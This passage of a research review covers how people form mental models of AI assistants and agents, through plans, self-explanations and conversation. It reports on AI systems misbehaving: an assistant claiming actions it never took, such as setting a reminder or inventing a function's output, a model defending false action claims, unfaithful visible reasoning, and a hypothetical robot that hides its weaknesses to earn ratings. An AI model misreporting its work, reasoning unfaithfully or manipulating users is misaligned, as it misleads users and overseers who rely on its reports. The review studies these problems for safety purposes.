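| What the request assumed | Conversations | Users who did it again in another conversation |
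|---|---|---|
| The assistant can read web pages | 221 | 18% |
| It can calculate like a calculator | 85 | 9% |
| It can run code | 84 | 10% |
| It can produce pictures, sound or video | 62 | 0% |

The assistant often failed to correct these beliefs. By an approximate count, it said it lacked some ability in only 25% of the conversations about web pages and 36% of those about running code. Sometimes it reported work it couldn't have done. When one user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, it said it had set one for 2 pm. It told another user that it had tested some code on a website. In a chess-like game, it reported that a random function had "returned the number 3", and admitted only when questioned that it had made the number up.

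No user asked for a picture in more than one conversation. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a missing picture is an obvious failure, whereas an invented summary of a web page looks like a success. But users may also have stopped using the assistant after an obvious failure. The logs also can't show what users believed, because some may have been testing what the assistant could do.

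Most current assistants can browse the web and run code, so many of these beliefs would now be correct. That makes false reports harder to spot, because a user can no longer dismiss "I ran the tests" as impossible. According to a technical report cited by O'Brien and colleagues, o3, a later OpenAI model, often claimed to have taken actions it hadn't and defended those claims when users challenged them. One remedy is for the software around the model to record every command the model runs. The user or another program can then compare the agent's report with a record the model didn't write.

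### Plans that look right

A stated plan gives people a chance to catch a mistake before the agent makes it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people use this chance. In the experiment, 248 people worked on six simulated everyday tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. All participants reported whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

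The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was flawed and three where it was correct. The table shows the results for the 63 people who could only watch. The trust figures are derived from the calibration scores, in which trust counted as correct only when the plan was faultless.

| Task | Agent's plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
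| Paying a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Booking a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Setting alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Booking flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of people trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the correct ones, so their trust was almost unrelated to whether the plan was correct.

The currency task shows how a plausible plan can fail. The agent put both exchanges into one step, but it could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one. The tutorial had covered the format plans should follow, yet nearly nine in ten people trusted this plan. In the Japan task, the plan was sound, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, a mistake that people could not have found by checking the plan.

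The credit card task is less clear evidence of misplaced trust, because the study counted anyone who trusted the plan as miscalibrated, even though the plan led to a correct result 78% of the time.

Letting people take part didn't improve the calibration of their trust. In all four groups, the average score for trust in plans was about 0.5, which is what someone who trusted every original plan would get. The effect on results was mixed. When people could edit the plan but not control individual actions, the success rate rose from 0% to 10% for the currency exchanges but fell from 95% to 75% for the alarms, because some people spoiled a good plan. Having people approve each action raised success on the Japan trip from 6% to 23%. Taking part also made the work more demanding.

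Current agents make far fewer planning mistakes than GPT-3.5 did, but the remaining mistakes may be even harder for people to notice among good plans.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system that tests the reasons for a language model's behaviour by experiment. It collects 30 of the model's responses to the same prompt, and a second language model looks for unexpected behaviour in them. The second model then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

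In one case, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain a short function, randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only 1 response in 30 was wrong.

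Further edits ruled out other explanations. Removing the surrounding code left the error rate at 93%. Adding a comment explaining what the inputs did lowered it only to 73%. Naming the inputs "upper" and "lower" gave an error rate of 57%. The names had misled the model, even though it usually traced each step of the calculation correctly.

The same method can show that a model's visible reasoning is unfaithful. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning, to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

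A model's visible reasoning can also leave out a cause without giving a false one. A user asked the same model for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. In 29 of 30 responses, the model portrayed him as peace-seeking, as if the user had asked for the real Wilson. The model planned the timeline in detail, but in 27 responses its reasoning contained nothing about how to portray him, so someone reading it to predict the story would have had no warning. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the model gave the peace-seeking portrayal in only 3 of 30 responses.

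After-the-fact explanations can also be plausible without being true. Karvonen and colleagues gave models stories about personal disputes, along with the user's opinion about whether the writer was at fault. The opinion changed the model's verdict in half the test cases and made almost no difference in the other half. When asked to explain their verdicts, the untrained Qwen models almost never mentioned the user's opinion. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that saw the same conversations from outside, attributed the verdict to the user's opinion every time. Neither the Qwen models' explanations nor Claude's distinguished the cases where the opinion mattered from those where it didn't.

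### Do self-explanations help people predict the model?

An unfaithful explanation could still be useful if it helped people predict what the model would do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with a counterfactual simulation. Participants saw a yes/no question and a model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a changed version of the question, first without its explanation and then with it.

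A group of volunteers and two language-model judges, one weaker than the other, made the predictions. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15. Visible reasoning and after-the-fact accounts helped about equally. The explanations also made the judges less likely to predict that the model would repeat its first answer, especially when that answer had been wrong.

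The results for people were much weaker. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with the explanations. This gain of about 15 correct predictions out of 700 could easily be due to chance or to a second look at the question. The volunteers' average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth report an improvement for both humans and judges, but they acknowledge that the human study was small.

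The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that provide school lunches to eligible pupils, which a participant could apply to a follow-up question about school lunches. Explanations didn't help when the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't addressed. Some explanations led people to abandon a correct prediction because of a convincing detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer.

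The judges were also poor substitutes for people, matching the volunteers' yes/no predictions only about 60% of the time. Judges first had to decide whether they could infer the answer, while people always had to guess. Part of the judges' gain may have come from being more willing to answer once they had an explanation.

### What the explanation contains

A later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compared self-explanations with data-driven ones. Three small language models answered questions about short passages. A judge, GPT-5-mini, then used explanations of those answers to predict the models' answers to other questions about the same passages. The models wrote some of the explanations themselves. The data-driven ones came from a method that changes parts of the passage to find which ones influence the answer, then puts the result into words.

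| Explanation shown to the judge | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 10 to 17 |
| The model's account after answering | 3 to 4 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten by a language model | 2 |
| The most influential word or phrase, in a fixed template | −1 to 1 |

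Rewriting the evidence in more fluent English removed most of its value. After-the-fact accounts also did much worse than step-by-step reasoning, although the two had been equally useful in the yes/no study.

This doesn't necessarily mean that step-by-step reasoning revealed how the models worked, because one model's reasoning also helped the judge predict a different model. Llama's reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 24 points when predicting Llama and by an average of 18 points when predicting the other two models. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore seems to have come from information about the passage that would help predict any competent reader's answers. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage didn't mention the office that the next question was about.

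In the hospital example, an equivalent explanation would teach the nurse about the building. It would help her predict what any sensible robot would do, but she wouldn't learn from it where this robot differs from a sensible one.

### Why the results differ

Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit when they used self-explanations to predict unusual behaviour. Five language models of different strengths saw a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change what the target model did, both with and without the target model's explanation. Explanations from the untrained Qwen models didn't help any of the five.

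The researchers then trained the Qwen models to produce explanations that, like those from their experiments, named specific causes and the edits that would test them. These explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. The trained models had learned to name precise causes confidently, but the causes were often wrong.

A simple calculation shows how the same explanation can have opposite effects. Suppose a reader is right in a fraction *b* of cases without help, and the explanation points to the right answer in a fraction *e*. If she follows the explanation in a fraction *d* of cases, chosen without regard to who is right, her accuracy changes by

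*d · (e − b)*

If an explanation is right 70% of the time and readers follow it in half the cases, a reader who is right 55% of the time without it gains 7.5 percentage points, and one who is right 80% of the time loses 5. The stronger reader can avoid this loss only if she can tell which explanations to ignore.

How well self-explanations help to predict a model also depends on the type of behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues contrast their results with a 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, which found that self-explanations do help when models classify cases from tables of facts. There, an explanation can name the few facts that decided the case. Karvonen's conversations were often long and messy, with several possible causes for the model's behaviour, and the system had selected them because the model did something unexpected. An explanation that gives the sensible reason for an answer will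 be much better for predicting sensible behaviour than odd mistakes.

Methods for improving explanations may work only on the kind of test they were designed for. Many studies plant a hint in a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and check whether the model acknowledges the hint's influence. Karvonen and colleagues report that a training method by Hase and Potts (2026) improved results by 35 points on planted hints but by only 2 points on more general questions. A planted hint gives researchers one obvious possible cause to check, whereas a nurse who wants to know why the robot was late has to consider many.

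### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

People learn about each other's reasons partly by asking, because they assume a person knows things about herself that others can't see. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this assumption holds for language models. They trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would have changed their own behaviour.

The training worked well, even on kinds of conversation that it hadn't covered. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that its verdict on a dispute would change without the user's opinion. After training, the model gave this answer in 82% of the cases where the answer was true and 9% of those where it was false.

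But Llama 3.1, trained on the same data about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. An earlier study of the same two models had found that each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did, but that study used planted hints. On the broader test, the models seem to have learned facts about their behaviour without introspection. If that is true of the robot too, the nurse could learn as much from a separate program trained on the robot's past trips as from the robot itself.

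Another approach is to read the model's internal activity. Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong predictor access to three tools that turn this activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools made its predictions better than reading the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but one of them explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. In the parameter-name example, this would be like learning that the network represented "max" and "min" and a range of numbers, but not that one had led to the other.

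The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to have a hidden quirk. Such a quirk is easier to notice because it can show up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. Ordinary mistakes come from something already in the prompt, and the difficulty is working out which part matters.

### An agent that teaches people about itself

A fixed explanation can't adapt to what a particular reader has misunderstood. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes using conversation to solve this. In agentic interpretability, an LLM helps a user build a better mental model of it over several exchanges. It keeps track of what the user knows and where they are confused, and uses this to decide what to explain next.

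This goes further than the dialogues about plans described earlier, in which the robot mainly responds to the user's objections. Suppose the nurse asks why the robot took the ramp, and her question suggests she thinks it can use any lift. A robot of this kind would explain the route and, without being asked, mention that it can't use the old lift in the east wing. It might then describe a delivery to the east wing and ask her what she expects it to do.

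Kim and colleagues focus mainly on knowledge that people don't yet have. They imagine a chess program that works out which ideas a player has mastered, then teaches her a new one through puzzles slightly beyond her ability. They contrast this conversational approach with "inspective" methods, which examine the network's internal parts. Conversation is more flexible but less complete, because a model may never mention some important behaviour.

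Kim and colleagues make this proposal in a position paper, without an experiment, and explain why it would be hard to test. The user's replies shape what the model says next, so no two people receive the same explanation. Users also differ in what they know and how they like to learn, and small changes in wording can change where the conversation goes. Researchers therefore can't easily repeat a conversation or change one thing at a time. They also can't observe a mental model directly, so they have to measure something else, such as whether the user can predict what the system will do or do a task better.

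Language models could stand in for users in early tests. But in the yes/no study, the judges' answers often differed from people's, so a method that teaches simulated users well may not work for real users.

Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that models often don't know why they behave as they do. They compare the models to native speakers who use grammar correctly but can't explain its rules, and suggest that the user and the model could work out the answer together by trying examples. This seems more promising than asking the model for a reason and accepting it. If the nurse asks "What would you do if the lift were free?" and then sends the robot when the lift is free, she can check its answer against what it does.

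### When both sides attribute a mind to the other

In mutual theory of mind, a user and an agent each form a view of the other's mind and revise it based on the other's replies. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied this in 23,400 simulated conversations, with language models playing both the users and the assistants. The researchers gave each user a characteristic, such as being outgoing or knowing little about AI, and told the assistant to be neutral, supportive of the user's independence, or sycophantic.

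A program then labelled each message in which one side treated itself or the other as having a mind. About 34% of the simulated users' messages treated the assistant this way. Nine of 13 user characteristics raised the rate, by 3 to 13 percentage points on average. Describing the user as anxious about close relationships raised it the most.

Instructions to be sycophantic raised the share of messages in which the assistant attributed a mind to itself by 15 percentage points, but barely changed how often users attributed one to the assistant. Assistants were 11 points more likely to present themselves as having a mind just after a user had treated them that way, while users were only 2 points more likely to treat an assistant as having a mind just after it had presented itself that way. Part of this difference may arise because users ask for opinions and assistants give them.

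The results depended heavily on which model played the user. The share of user messages that attributed a mind to the assistant ranged from 18% with one model to 53% with another. Making the simulated user anxious about relationships raised that share by 24 percentage points with one model and by less than 2 with another. Yan and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses to test in studies with people, and warn against concluding that sycophantic assistants are safe. They cite another project in which an AI's characteristics mattered much more to real people than to simulated ones.

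The study's labels record how often simulated users talked as if the assistant had a mind, but not whether what they attributed to it was accurate. A message such as "What do you think?" counted as attributing a mind to the assistant. A nurse could ask the robot this every day without knowing when it will fail, and an engineer who never uses such language might predict its behavior perfectly. The labels therefore don't measure the theory of mind that goal-driven explanation is supposed to build.

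### A teacher that can also persuade

As with model reconciliation, an agent that can model a person's beliefs can also manipulate her. Suppose the robot can tell that the nurse overestimates how much its gripper can hold. It could warn her before she loads the saline. But if its makers had trained it to get high satisfaction ratings, it might learn to avoid the subject, because admitting a weakness tends to lower ratings. Both robots would need the same model of her beliefs, and she might find the one that avoids the subject more pleasant to talk to.

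Kim and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that the model's picture of the user may affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways, and that their approach may not suit high-stakes uses where a model could be deceptive. To make deception harder, they suggest that researchers could question a model while changing its internal activity, and check whether its explanations match the effects of the changes. Long questioning might also reveal contradictions. Neither idea protects the nurse from a model that sincerely repeats a wrong explanation, since that explanation could still be consistent.

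A more practical safeguard is to have someone other than the agent choose the final test. In the chess example, the program writes quizzes that reveal what the player has misunderstood, which is useful for teaching. But a model that chooses the final test could favour cases that its explanation handles well, even without intending to deceive. At the hospital, an engineer could set the nurse's simulation test and compare her predictions and confidence before and after she talks to the robot. If her confidence rose but her accuracy didn't, the robot would have persuaded her without teaching her anything useful about itself.
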